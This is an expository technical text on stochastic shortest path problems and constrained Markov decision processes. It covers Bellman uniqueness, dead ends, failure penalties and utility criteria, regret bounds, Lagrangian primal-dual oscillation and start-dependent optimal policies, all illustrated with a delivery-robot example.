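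*An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) traces the problem of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Other authors had called the problem "first passage" or "transient programming" before Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis named it the stochastic shortest path problem.

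### Two conditions and what they guarantee

A policy is *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and *improper* otherwise. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that

1. at least one proper policy exists, and
2. every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

If every action outside the goal has a positive cost, the condition on improper policies holds automatically. Some costs may also be negative, provided that every policy that might never reach the goal has infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

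For finitely many states and actions, the Bellman equation

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big], \qquad V^*(g) = 0,$$

then has exactly one solution, which is the lowest achievable expected cost. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to it from any starting table, and some optimal policy is proper, deterministic and independent of history. Discounted problems have much the same guarantees, but their proof relied on $\gamma$ to shrink the error at each round, and here there is no $\gamma$.

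A small example from the same paper has one state besides the goal. The agent can stay there at a cost of 1 or move to the goal at a cost of 2, so the Bellman procedure turns a guess $x$ into $\min\{1+x,\, 2\}$. Guesses of $-5$ and $-3$ become $-4$ and $-2$, which are still 2 apart. Every guess below 1 rises by 1, so the procedure is not a contraction under any measure of distance. It still reaches the right answer, 2, from any starting guess, but it takes 1,002 rounds from $-1{,}000$.

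Uniqueness therefore needs another argument. Suppose a finite table $x$ solves the equation, and let $\mu$ be a policy that picks the minimising actions.

1. Substituting the equation into itself $t$ times shows that $x(s)$ equals the expected cost of the first $t$ steps under $\mu$, plus the expected value of $x$ in the state reached after $t$ steps.
2. The table has finitely many entries, so that last term is bounded. The expected cost of the first $t$ steps is then bounded too, however large $t$ becomes. An improper policy would have infinite cost from some state, so $\mu$ must be proper.
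3. Under a proper policy the agent ends up at the goal, where $x$ is zero. The last term vanishes as $t$ grows, and $x$ is exactly the expected cost of $\mu$.
4. Let $x'$ be another solution, with policy $\mu'$. Since $x$ takes the minimum over actions, using the actions of $\mu'$ instead can only raise the right-hand side. Hence $x$ is at most the cost of $\mu'$, which is $x'$. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives $x' \le x$.

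The procedure is again a contraction if *all* policies are proper, as they are in the delivery example. Let $\xi(s)$ be the longest expected time to the goal from $s$ under any policy, and weight the error in each state by dividing it by $\xi(s)$. Each round then multiplies the largest weighted error by at most $(\xi_{\max}-1)/\xi_{\max}$. In the delivery example, $\xi_{\max}$ is 19, at the start of the blocked route, so this bound is about 0.947. Guin and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, use this weighting to prove that their learning algorithms converge. They note that earlier work had proved that Q-learning converges under the weaker 1991 conditions.

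The guarantees may fail when there are infinitely many actions to choose from. Bertsekas and Yu (2013) recall the blackmailer's problem in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*. A blackmailer repeatedly demands an amount $u$ between 0 and 1, and the victim stops paying with probability $u^2$. If the blackmailer always demands the same amount, the victim eventually stops paying, and the blackmailer earns $u/u^2 = 1/u$ on average. A smaller demand always earns more on average, so no constant demand is best.

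### Cycles that cost nothing

The condition on improper policies fails in some very simple problems. Bertsekas and Yu give an example with one state besides the goal, where the agent can either stay at cost $a$ or move to the goal at cost $b$. The Bellman equation is $J = \min\{a + J,\; b\}$.

- If $a > 0$, the only solution is $J = b$, and the agent should leave.
- If $a = 0$, every number up to $b$ is a solution. When $b$ is positive the cheapest policy is to loop forever at cost 0, yet the Bellman procedure gets stuck at $b$ from any guess above it and does not move at all from a guess below.
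- If $a < 0$, no finite number solves the equation. Each extra loop lowers the total, and the optimal cost is $-\infty$.

If the robot could wait at the depot at no cost, it would minimise its expected cost by never setting out, since 0 is less than 3.8. The designer presumably wants the best *proper* policy. When a proper policy exists and the optimal cost is finite, Bertsekas and Yu prove that the Bellman procedure finds the lowest cost among proper policies from any starting table whose entries are all at least that cost. If costs are non-negative, the designer can also fix the problem by raising every cost to at least some small $\varepsilon$, solving the modified problem and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero, because looping forever has infinite cost for any positive $\varepsilon$.

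Rewarding arrival without a step cost or a discount has a similar defect. The robot gets a reward for delivering, but the reward is the same whether it delivers today or next year, so it has no reason to deliver sooner.

Even when every step has a positive cost, an agent may never reach the goal if the objective doesn't add the costs up. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, minimise the highest cost of any single step in a trip, an objective that might suit a robot squeezing past obstacles. After a step of cost 3, further steps costing 3 or less don't raise that maximum, so the robot may circle forever. They ensure that it reaches the goal by setting a maximum number of steps.

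### Every discounted problem is a goal problem

Discounted reward can be rewritten as cost to a goal, using the reading of $\gamma$ as a probability of continuing. Keep the states and actions of the discounted MDP, set $c = -R$, and add a new goal $g$. After each action the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise carries on as before:

$$T'(g \mid s,a) = 1-\gamma, \qquad T'(s' \mid s,a) = \gamma\, T(s' \mid s,a).$$

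The chance of ending does not depend on the state or action, so under every policy the process is still running at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$. Given that it is still running, its states and actions have the same distribution as in the original problem. The expected cost is therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

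and the two problems rank all policies alike. The probability of missing $g$ for $n$ steps is $\gamma^n$, so every policy is proper and both 1991 conditions hold, whatever the signs of the rewards. The expected time to $g$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ from every state. Putting that in for $\xi_{\max}$ gives a contraction factor of exactly $\gamma$, which is the result for discounted problems.

Xu, Wei and Chen (2026) note in *OPSRL-SSP* that fixed-length tasks also fit this form if the state includes the time. Guin and Bhatnagar also include average-cost problems. However, the goal $g$ in the construction is different from the designer's goal. In the rewritten delivery task, the robot reaches $g$ either by delivering the parcel or when a random interruption ends the trip, but only delivery earns a reward.

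### Why a discounted arrival reward can pick the other route

A designer with a goal in mind often writes a reward of 1 for reaching it, adds a discount and assumes that this means "get there quickly". It does if arrival times are certain. Suppose, though, that a blocked bridge takes 40 steps instead of 20. The bridge now takes $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 40 = 5.8$ steps on average, so expected cost favours the road. The discounted reward depends on $\gamma$:

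| Objective | Bridge | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected steps | 5.8 | 5 | Road |
| Arrival reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.730 | 0.590 | Bridge |
| Arrival reward, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.949 | 0.951 | Road |

The choice switches at a $\gamma$ of about 0.986. Writing rewards instead of costs is not to blame. A discounted cost of 1 per step adds up to

$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

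which ranks the routes exactly as the arrival reward does. The discount makes the difference, because $\gamma^T$ is a *convex* function of the arrival time: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out, which is why a longer blockage barely lowers the bridge's value at $\gamma = 0.9$. For any convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

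$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] \ge \gamma^{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

A trip that always took 5.8 steps would be worth 0.543. The bridge also takes 5.8 steps on average, but it is worth 0.730, as much as a trip that always takes about 3 steps. The difference comes entirely from the spread of the bridge's arrival times. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bridge is worth as much as a trip that always takes 5.2 steps, and this figure approaches the average of 5.8 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

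The same flattening also makes permanent failure count for too little. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies robots that can get trapped by steep slopes or staircases. It shows that with undiscounted step costs, the best plan is certain to reach the goal whenever such a plan exists. Discounting removes this guarantee. If the bridge had a 10% chance of dropping the robot into the river for good, its expected discounted arrival reward at $\gamma = 0.9$ would still be higher than that of the perfectly safe road, 0.729 compared with 0.590. The bridge would also be better under discounted step costs, because a cost of 1 per step forever adds up to only 10.

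### When every route may fail

A *dead end* is a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. If the agent can avoid all dead ends from its starting state, expected cost still works as the objective, as long as the policy is required to be proper from that state. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), Kolobov, Mausam and Weld find that allowing avoidable dead ends affects computation more than it affects the objective. A method that updates every state never converges, because the estimated costs of the dead ends grow without bound. A search that updates only the states reachable under the current best policy stops visiting dead ends as their estimated costs rise, and can then finish.

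Expected cost is an unreliable way to compare policies when every policy might fail to reach the goal. If a stranded robot keeps incurring a cost of 1 per step, every policy has infinite expected cost, so no policy is better than another. If a stranded robot incurs no further cost, a policy can sometimes lower its expected cost by failing early. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example in which one action reaches the goal with probability 0.95 at an expected cost of 1.1. Another reaches it with probability 0.05 but earns 1 unit immediately, and its expected cost is $-0.9$. Minimizing expected cost selects the second action, even though it is far less likely to reach the goal.

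To compare the alternatives, suppose both routes in the delivery example are risky. The bridge succeeds with probability 0.9, taking 2 steps when it does, and the road succeeds with probability 0.98, taking 5 steps when it does.

The simplest criterion, **maximum goal probability**, ignores costs and maximises the chance of reaching the goal, so it picks the road. Computing this maximum also identifies dead ends, the states where it is zero. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) finds them by assigning a cost of $-1$ to entering the goal and 0 to everything else. Zero-cost cycles are again a problem, because two states that lead only to each other can both have an estimated success probability of 1 and still satisfy the Bellman equation. An algorithm that starts from optimistic estimates, such as the one by Kolobov and colleagues, therefore has to find and remove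 these loops.

**A finite penalty.** The designer can instead put a price $D$ on failure. If a failed trip costs $D$ in place of its path cost, the expected costs are

$$\text{bridge: } 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1D = 1.8 + 0.1D, \qquad \text{road: } 0.98 \times 5 + 0.02D = 4.9 + 0.02D.$$

They are equal when $0.08D = 3.1$, or $D = 38.75$. Below that the robot should take the bridge, and above it the road. Over 100 deliveries the road saves 8 parcels and costs 310 more steps, so the choice turns on whether a parcel is worth 38.75 steps. (If a failed trip also costs the steps of its route, the figure is 37.5.)

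Kolobov and colleagues noticed that this scheme can give a state from which success is still possible a higher expected cost than a dead end. For example, a state's only action might cost $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and lead to the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise to a dead end. The state's expected cost is then $\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon$, whereas a dead end costs $D$. They fix this by letting the agent give up in any state at a cost of $D$, so that no state costs more than $D$. $D$ then measures how much the goal is worth. With this option, the delivery robot should stay at the depot if $D$ is below 2, since even the bridge would cost more than giving up.

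Some failures can't sensibly be given a finite cost, and Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbers on Everest. If $D$ is infinite, every policy that risks failure has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank these policies. They and Teichteil-Königsbuch therefore use a *lexicographic* order, which compares policies by one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. The agent first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then, among the policies that achieve the maximum, minimises the average cost of the trips that succeed. Probability has to come first because a robot that minimised only the average cost of successful trips could improve its score by abandoning the parcel whenever a trip turned out to be long.

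In any one problem, a large enough penalty leads to the same choice as the lexicographic rule. But Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that no fixed penalty $D$ is large enough for every problem. No fixed discount factor works for every problem either. They also object to the lexicographic rule because it can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. In their test problem, a person must cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. The lexicographic rule always sends the person 201 steps round by a distant bridge, however weak the current is. In the delivery example, the rule would choose a third route of 5,000 steps over the road if that route succeeded with probability 0.981.

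**Expected utility.** Freire and Delgado's alternative gives each trajectory with total cost $C$ the utility

$$U = u(C) + K \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}],$$

where $u$ falls as cost rises but stays between two bounds, and $K$ is a bonus for success. If $K$ exceeds the distance between the bounds, every successful trip is better than every failure, no matter how long the successful trip takes. A policy with a lower chance of success can still win if it is cheap enough. If $P$ and $P'$ are the success probabilities of two policies with $P' < P$, and the bounds are 1 apart, the riskier policy can win only if $P'/P > K/(1+K)$. This limit holds in every environment, which is something neither a penalty nor a discount can offer.

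The experiments use $u(C) = e^{-0.1C}$. With a cost of 1 per step, this equals the discounted arrival reward at $\gamma = 0.905$, so for trips that reach the goal, only the bonus $K$ is new. If a stranded robot keeps accumulating cost, a failed trip has zero utility, and the bridge is worth $0.737 + 0.9K$ against $0.594 + 0.98K$ for the road. The bridge is better below $K = 1.78$, and the road is better above it. Above $K = 11.25$, the road would be better even if crossing the bridge took no time, however long the road took.

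| Criterion for the risky delivery | Bridge | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability, alone or lexicographic | 0.90 | 0.98 | Road |
| Expected cost, $D = 20$ | 3.8 | 5.3 | Bridge |
| Expected cost, $D = 100$ | 11.8 | 6.9 | Road |
| Arrival reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.729 | 0.579 | Bridge |
| Arrival reward, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.882 | 0.932 | Road |
| Utility, $K = 1$ | 1.637 | 1.574 | Bridge |
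| Utility, $K = 2$ | 2.537 | 2.554 | Road |

Under the utility criterion, the policy needs to know the total cost so far as well as the current state, because the utility lost by taking another step depends on that total. With $K = 1$, a robot that starts at the depot should take the bridge, but one that has already taken 6 steps to get there should take the road, because it has less utility left to lose from delay while the bonus is unchanged. With a finite penalty for failure, the policy doesn't need to track the total, so this approach is easier when someone can say how large the penalty should be. A designer who would rather set an acceptable failure rate needs a constraint, which the next section covers.

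### What learning costs when the transitions are unknown

All of these calculations assume that the robot knows the probabilities. If it doesn't, it has to find them out by making deliveries, some of which will be slower than necessary. Researchers measure this loss by the *regret* over $K$ episodes,

$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k - K\, V^*(s_0),$$

where $C_k$ is the actual cost of episode $k$ and $V^*(s_0)$ is the expected cost of the best proper policy. (From here on $K$ counts episodes.) A robot that made 100 deliveries by the road before it first tried the original bridge would have a regret of 120. If even one episode never ends, the regret is infinite, so a learner has to reach the goal every time as well as keep its costs down.

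Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, prove that no algorithm can avoid a regret of order

$$B_\star \sqrt{SAK}$$

in the worst case. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, each step costs at most 1, and $B_\star$ is the optimal policy's expected cost from the worst state. For the delivery, $B_\star$ is 19, the cost from the start of the blocked route. The excess cost *per episode* therefore falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{K}$, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The proved constant is only $1/1024$, so the formula describes how the loss grows and is no forecast of its size. It also assumes that $B_\star$ is at least 2. For $B_\star$ up to one half, a later paper proves a bound of order $\sqrt{B_\star SAK}$, which is larger.

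A policy computed from poor estimates may never reach the goal, a difficulty peculiar to goal problems. A learner that keeps one policy for a whole episode could therefore be stuck forever. The simpler algorithm of Cohen and colleagues recomputes its policy mid-episode whenever it is about to take an action it has tried too few times. Like most methods in this field, it is *optimistic*, meaning that it plans with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data, so it tries actions that might turn out to be good. Their best algorithm has regret of order $B_\star S\sqrt{AK}$, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

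Two papers closed this gap in 2021. *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) cuts each episode into intervals somewhat longer than the optimal policy's expected time to the goal. It adds a cost of $8B_\star$ when an interval ends before the agent reaches the goal, then applies an algorithm for tasks of fixed length. This requires upper bounds on both the optimal cost and the optimal time. *Stochastic Shortest Path* (Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues, 2021) does not need these bounds. Its algorithm, EB-SSP, lowers the estimated cost of rarely tried actions and gives every action a small fictitious chance of leading straight to the goal. All policies are proper in the altered model, so planning always converges, and the alteration fades as data accumulate.

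A later *posterior sampling* algorithm by Xu and colleagues also matches the lower bound on regret, up to logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as $K$ grows. In posterior sampling, the learner draws a plausible set of transition probabilities at random and plans as if they were true. Earlier versions did well in experiments, but their proved regret bounds exceeded the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. The new algorithm draws several candidates for each state and action instead of one, and plans with the most favourable. The number of candidates grows only logarithmically with time. On random MDPs and grid worlds, it was competitive with the earlier posterior sampler and the best optimistic algorithms, so the improvement is mainly in the theoretical guarantee. Unlike EB-SSP, it needs a bound on $B_\star$ as input.

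Low regret in a goal problem does not guarantee a good policy to use after training. For tasks of fixed length, a designer can pick a policy at random from those used in training and expect it to be good. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, explain that this fails for goal problems because the learner may switch policies several times within an episode and can have low regret even if none of those policies is proper. Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, describe a related problem with a method that infers the values of actions directly. An approximation that simplifies the computation can put substantial probability on policies that never reach the goal.

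To obtain a single policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from every state, Tarbouriech and colleagues assume a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action. When all costs are positive, a number of queries of order

$$\frac{B_\star^3\, \Gamma S A}{c_{\min}\, \varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest cost and $\Gamma$ the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The smallest cost matters because a cheap trip can be a very long one. An expected cost of $B_\star$ allows up to $B_\star/c_{\min}$ steps on average, and small errors in the estimated probabilities build up along the way. If some costs are zero this allowance is unlimited, so the algorithm competes only with policies whose expected time to the goal is within a chosen multiple of the fastest possible, and the number of queries grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$.

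## What changes when some costs must stay under a limit?

A designer who cannot say how many steps a lost parcel is worth may still know how many failures are acceptable. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, lets the designer state such limits directly. Besides the reward $R$ it has $K$ separate costs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with limits $d_1, \dots, d_K$, and the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, K.$$

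$J_f(\pi)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$ from the given start distribution, discounted if the objective is discounted. A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*.

Suppose the robot's customer accepts at most a 5% chance that a delivery takes more than 10 steps. Only the blocked trip takes that long, so the designer can add a second cost of 1 for entering the blocked route and limit its expected total to 0.05. A robot that takes the bridge with probability $q$ is late with probability $0.1q$, so $q$ can be at most 0.5. Its expected number of steps, $5 - 1.2q$, falls as $q$ rises, so the robot does best by taking the bridge half the time, averaging 4.4 steps.

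### A linear program over occupancy measures

Expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure, and so are the limits. The whole problem is therefore a linear program, which Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a) R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le d_i$$

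together with the flow constraint from the first section. A solver finds the best $\mu$, which determines the policy as before.

When the reward and all the costs use the same discount factor, every policy shares its occupancy measure with a memoryless one, so the agent gains nothing by remembering its past. This no longer holds when the discount factors differ, and even deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints can then be NP-hard, which means that probably no fast algorithm solves every case. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) attributes the NP-hardness result to Eugene Feinberg.

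### How much randomness the best policy needs

Without limits, at least one corner of the polytope of occupancy measures is always optimal, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A limit cuts off part of the polytope and creates new corners partway along the old edges. In the delivery example, the polytope is a line segment from "always road" to "always bridge", and the limit cuts it somewhere between its ends.

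The number of limits bounds how much the agent has to randomize. A corner solution of a linear program has at most as many non-zero entries as the program has constraints, not counting $\mu \ge 0$. This program has one flow equation per state and one inequality for each of the $K$ limits. Each state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero entry, which leaves at most $K$ entries for additional actions in those states. With one limit, the agent has to choose at random in at most one state, between two actions. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) takes this bound from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained problems, and *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a similar one for average reward.

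The agent can also do all its randomising at the start. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) notes that with $K$ limits, it is enough to draw one of $K+1$ deterministic policies and follow it to the end. This can take far fewer random choices than a memoryless policy that randomises in a single state, because that policy randomises again at every visit, perhaps infinitely often. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies that need at most $K$ random choices along a trajectory.

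Some designers will not want a policy that randomises. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that randomisation is hard to justify to customers or regulators because it makes decisions difficult to explain and reproduce. For the robot, the best deterministic policy is the road, which takes 0.6 steps more than the mixture. In larger problems the loss can be as big as the difference between the best and the worst policy. Deterministic policies that meet the limits are also harder to find. Consider an agent that moves between $N$ towns and earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. Under a deterministic policy, its discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ exactly when it returns home every $N$ steps, which requires a round trip through every town. If two limits force the total to equal this value, deciding whether a deterministic policy can meet them is the same as deciding whether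 such a tour exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

(The robot strictly prefers a mixture to both of its ingredients. This violates an axiom of rational choice called independence, which matters for the later question of whether one reward can express every objective.)

### The Lagrangian and the price of a limit

The standard way to handle a limit is to charge for exceeding it. The *Lagrangian* gives each limit a price $\lambda_i \ge 0$, called a *multiplier*:

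$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

When the multipliers $\lambda$ are fixed, maximizing $L$ is an ordinary MDP problem with reward $R - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$, apart from a constant in the objective. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy achieves for a given $\lambda$, and $J^*$ the highest return of any policy that meets the cost limits.

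1. For a feasible policy every bracket is zero or negative, so $L(\pi,\lambda) \ge J_R(\pi)$. Hence $D(\lambda) \ge J^*$ at any prices. This is *weak duality*.
2. The lowest of these upper bounds, $\min_\lambda D(\lambda)$, is the value of the *dual* linear program. A linear program with a finite optimum has the same value as its dual, so $\min_\lambda D(\lambda) = J^*$. This is *strong duality*.
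3. Suppose there is one limit and some policy $\hat\pi$ meets it with an amount $\xi$ to spare. At the best price $\lambda^*$, its Lagrangian value is $J_R(\hat\pi) + \lambda^*\xi$, which cannot exceed $J^*$. So $\lambda^* \le (J^* - J_R(\hat\pi))/\xi$, and the search for the price has a known range.

*Slater's condition* is that such a policy exists. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) states that, under conditions of this type, strong duality holds and algorithms that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the Lagrange multipliers converge.

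In the delivery example it is easier to count steps, which reverses the signs. The priced cost is

$$5 - 1.2q + \lambda(0.1q - 0.05).$$

The bridge minimizes the Lagrangian when $\lambda$ is below 12, with a value of $3.8 + 0.05\lambda$. Above 12 the road does, with a value of $5 - 0.05\lambda$. At $\lambda = 12$ both values equal 4.4, the number of steps the best feasible policy takes. Slater's bound on $\lambda$ is also 12, because the road is 0.05 under the limit and takes 0.6 more steps than the optimum, and $0.6/0.05 = 12$.

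The multiplier is the average number of steps the robot saves for each additional late delivery the customer allows, here 12. If the customer accepted 6% late deliveries instead of 5%, the robot could take the bridge with probability 0.6 and save an average of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 steps per delivery.

Strong duality relies on mixtures. If the robot is not allowed to randomise, the best feasible cost is 5, but the best bound from the Lagrangian is still 4.4.

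### Why a fixed penalty fails and training oscillates

Dropping the limit and charging the price of 12 steps for each late delivery gives an ordinary MDP, but no price makes $q = 0.5$ its only optimal solution. At a price of 12, the bridge costs $3.8 + 0.1 \times 12 = 5$ steps, the same as the road and every mixture of the two, so a solver may return any of them. At 11.9 it returns the bridge, which is late twice as often as the customer allows, and at 12.1 it returns the road.

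*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each sign with probability one third, Alice breaks even whatever she plays, but Bob can then change his play and beat her unless she also plays each sign equally often. Likewise, the constrained optimum is the only one of the tied policies that gives no reason to change the weight on the cost. In problems with many states, the costs of the possible policies are often closer together, so a carefully chosen weight may produce a policy with a cost near the limit, but the designer still has to find that weight by trial and error.

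*Primal-dual* methods adjust the price during training. After each change to the policy, the multiplier moves in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}.$$

If the robot always takes the route with the lowest penalized cost and $\eta = 10$, the multiplier climbs from 0 to 12 in 24 updates, during which the robot always takes the bridge. After that, each bridge trip raises the multiplier by 0.5 and each road trip lowers it by 0.5, so the robot keeps switching between the two routes.

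Making the policy change gradually doesn't cure this. If $q$ and $\lambda$ both follow their gradients, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -0.1(\lambda - 12), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = 0.1(q - 0.5),$$

and the distance of $(q, \lambda)$ from $(0.5, 12)$ never changes. The pair circles the solution without approaching it (or runs into $q = 0$ or $q = 1$ if it starts too far away). By the time the price has reached the right level the policy has overshot, and the reverse happens half a turn later. In practice, Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, finds that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints poorly.

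The simplest of several remedies is to average over training time, because a robot that has spent half its training on each route has met the limit on average. But using that average requires storing many policies and choosing among them at random, which is awkward when the policies are large neural networks.

A second remedy is to update the policy and the multiplier at different speeds. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state and two actions, where the first action must have a probability of at least one half but costs more. When the multiplier moves faster than the policy, the policy settles at one half. When the policy moves faster, it keeps swinging between its extremes. According to the post, nearly all papers that use two speeds make the policy the faster of the two.

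*Optimistic* methods damp the cycle by extrapolating from recent gradients, so that each side responds to where the other is heading. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the final policy of one such method converges, not only the average.

Language-model training usually also includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. This penalty removes the ties. Suppose we subtract 0.1 times the KL divergence from the robot's reward, using a reference policy that takes each route half the time. The best $q$ then falls smoothly as the cost multiplier rises, from 0.73 at 11 to 0.5 at 12 and 0.27 at 13. A fixed multiplier can therefore produce the intended policy, but nobody knows the right value in advance, and it changes with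 the reference policy.

### When the best policy depends on the start

In an unconstrained MDP, one policy is best from every state. This is no longer guaranteed when expected total cost must stay under a limit, because the limit applies to the average over all starting states, and a higher cost from one leaves less room for cost from the others.

Suppose a fraction $b$ of deliveries start at the depot and the rest start at the last point on the road, one step from the customer. Those short trips are never late, so the overall chance of lateness is $0.1bq$, and the limit allows $q = 0.5/b$, capped at 1. If every delivery starts at the depot, the robot should take the bridge half the time. If only half do, it should always take the bridge, and 10% of the deliveries from the depot are then late.

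Choosing the best attainable costs separately for each starting state doesn't avoid this. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) shows that there may be no single policy that achieves all of those choices, because two starting states can lead to the same later state but require different behaviour there. An agent that remembers where it started could behave as each starting state requires, but its designer would have to solve a separate problem for each one.

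Tercan and Ozay ask how much the start distribution matters, and their best bound uses the dual program. That program has a value $W(s)$ for each state and a price for each limit, and the start distribution $\beta$ appears only in the quantity it minimises, never in its constraints. A dual solution for one start distribution, $(W^*, \lambda^*)$, therefore remains valid for any other distribution $\beta_1$, and weak duality turns it into a bound on the best feasible return:

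$$V^*(\beta_1) \le \sum_s \beta_1(s)\, W^*(s) - \sum_i \lambda_i^*\, \tau_i.$$

Their limits require totals to be *at least* $\tau_i$, so a cost limit $d_i$ becomes $\tau_i = -d_i$. For the delivery, the solution for trips that all start at the depot implies that no feasible policy averages fewer than $4b + 0.4$ steps. This bound equals the optimum when $b$ is at least one half. At $b = 0.25$ the bound is 1.4 steps, but the optimum is 1.7.

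Tercan and Ozay compared this bound with two others on 100 random CMDPs, each with 100 states and two limits. They solved each problem for a uniform start distribution, then bounded the optimum for other start distributions. Even for the distributions farthest from uniform, the median gap between the dual bound and the true optimum was 0.3%, compared with 9% for a bound from perturbation theory and 61% for one from concavity. Random problems may be a mild test, because an agent in them can quickly reach almost any state, so where it started soon has little effect on where it is.

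In their second, more structured test, a motor has to balance a pendulum upright, with one limit on the time it spends under water and another on energy. The dual bound was again very tight, but the policies did not transfer well to other start distributions. A policy passed on a distribution if it met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best return. Across 100 random start distributions, the policy optimised for starts near the top passed on 33%, the one for uniform starts on 51%, and the one for starts at the bottom on 1%. The policy for starts near the top usually failed by breaking the energy limit. A pendulum that starts there seldom falls, so during training the policy could waste energy in the rare cases when it did fall and still meet the limit. Re-solving the problem for every distribution took about 16 minutes, compared with 0.03 seconds using the bound.

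### Plans that stop looking optimal halfway

An agent that re-solves its problem partway through a trip treats its current state as a new starting point, so it may abandon a good plan. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) gives an example in which re-solving partway is certain to waste time.

A traveller wants to minimise the expected journey time from A to C while keeping its variance to at most 360 min². Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2, and the traveller finds out which when they reach either of two junctions, B and B′. Each junction is 10 minutes from A and 5 minutes from the other. From B, the rest of the journey takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. From B′, the direct road to C takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic, it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and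 150 with probability 0.2.

The best plan is to go to B′, then continue through B if traffic is normal or take the direct road if it is busy. This plan averages 71.2 minutes with a variance of 358.5. But if the traveller reaches B′, finds busy traffic and solves the problem again, the new solution is to go through B, because the direct road alone has a variance above 1,000, which exceeds the limit. A traveller who re-solves at B′ therefore goes through B whatever the traffic, and arrives 5 minutes later than by driving straight to B.

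A robot that tosses a coin at the depot has the same problem. Before the toss, its chance of being late is 5%. If the coin selects the bridge, the chance rises to 10%, so a robot that checked the limit again would refuse to cross and would always take the road, which takes 5 steps. To follow its original plan, the robot has to remember that the plan allowed a 10% chance of being late if the coin selects the bridge and none if it selects the road.

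Osogami and Morimura therefore look for limits under which replanning is harmless. They require that any policy that satisfies the limit now will also satisfy it at every later point. A cap on the worst possible total has this property, but in general a cap on the expected total or its variance does not. Another approach is to require that the limit hold again after every history the agent might reach. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that some deterministic policy is then optimal. For the robot, that policy is to take the road, because a late delivery is certain once it finds the bridge blocked.

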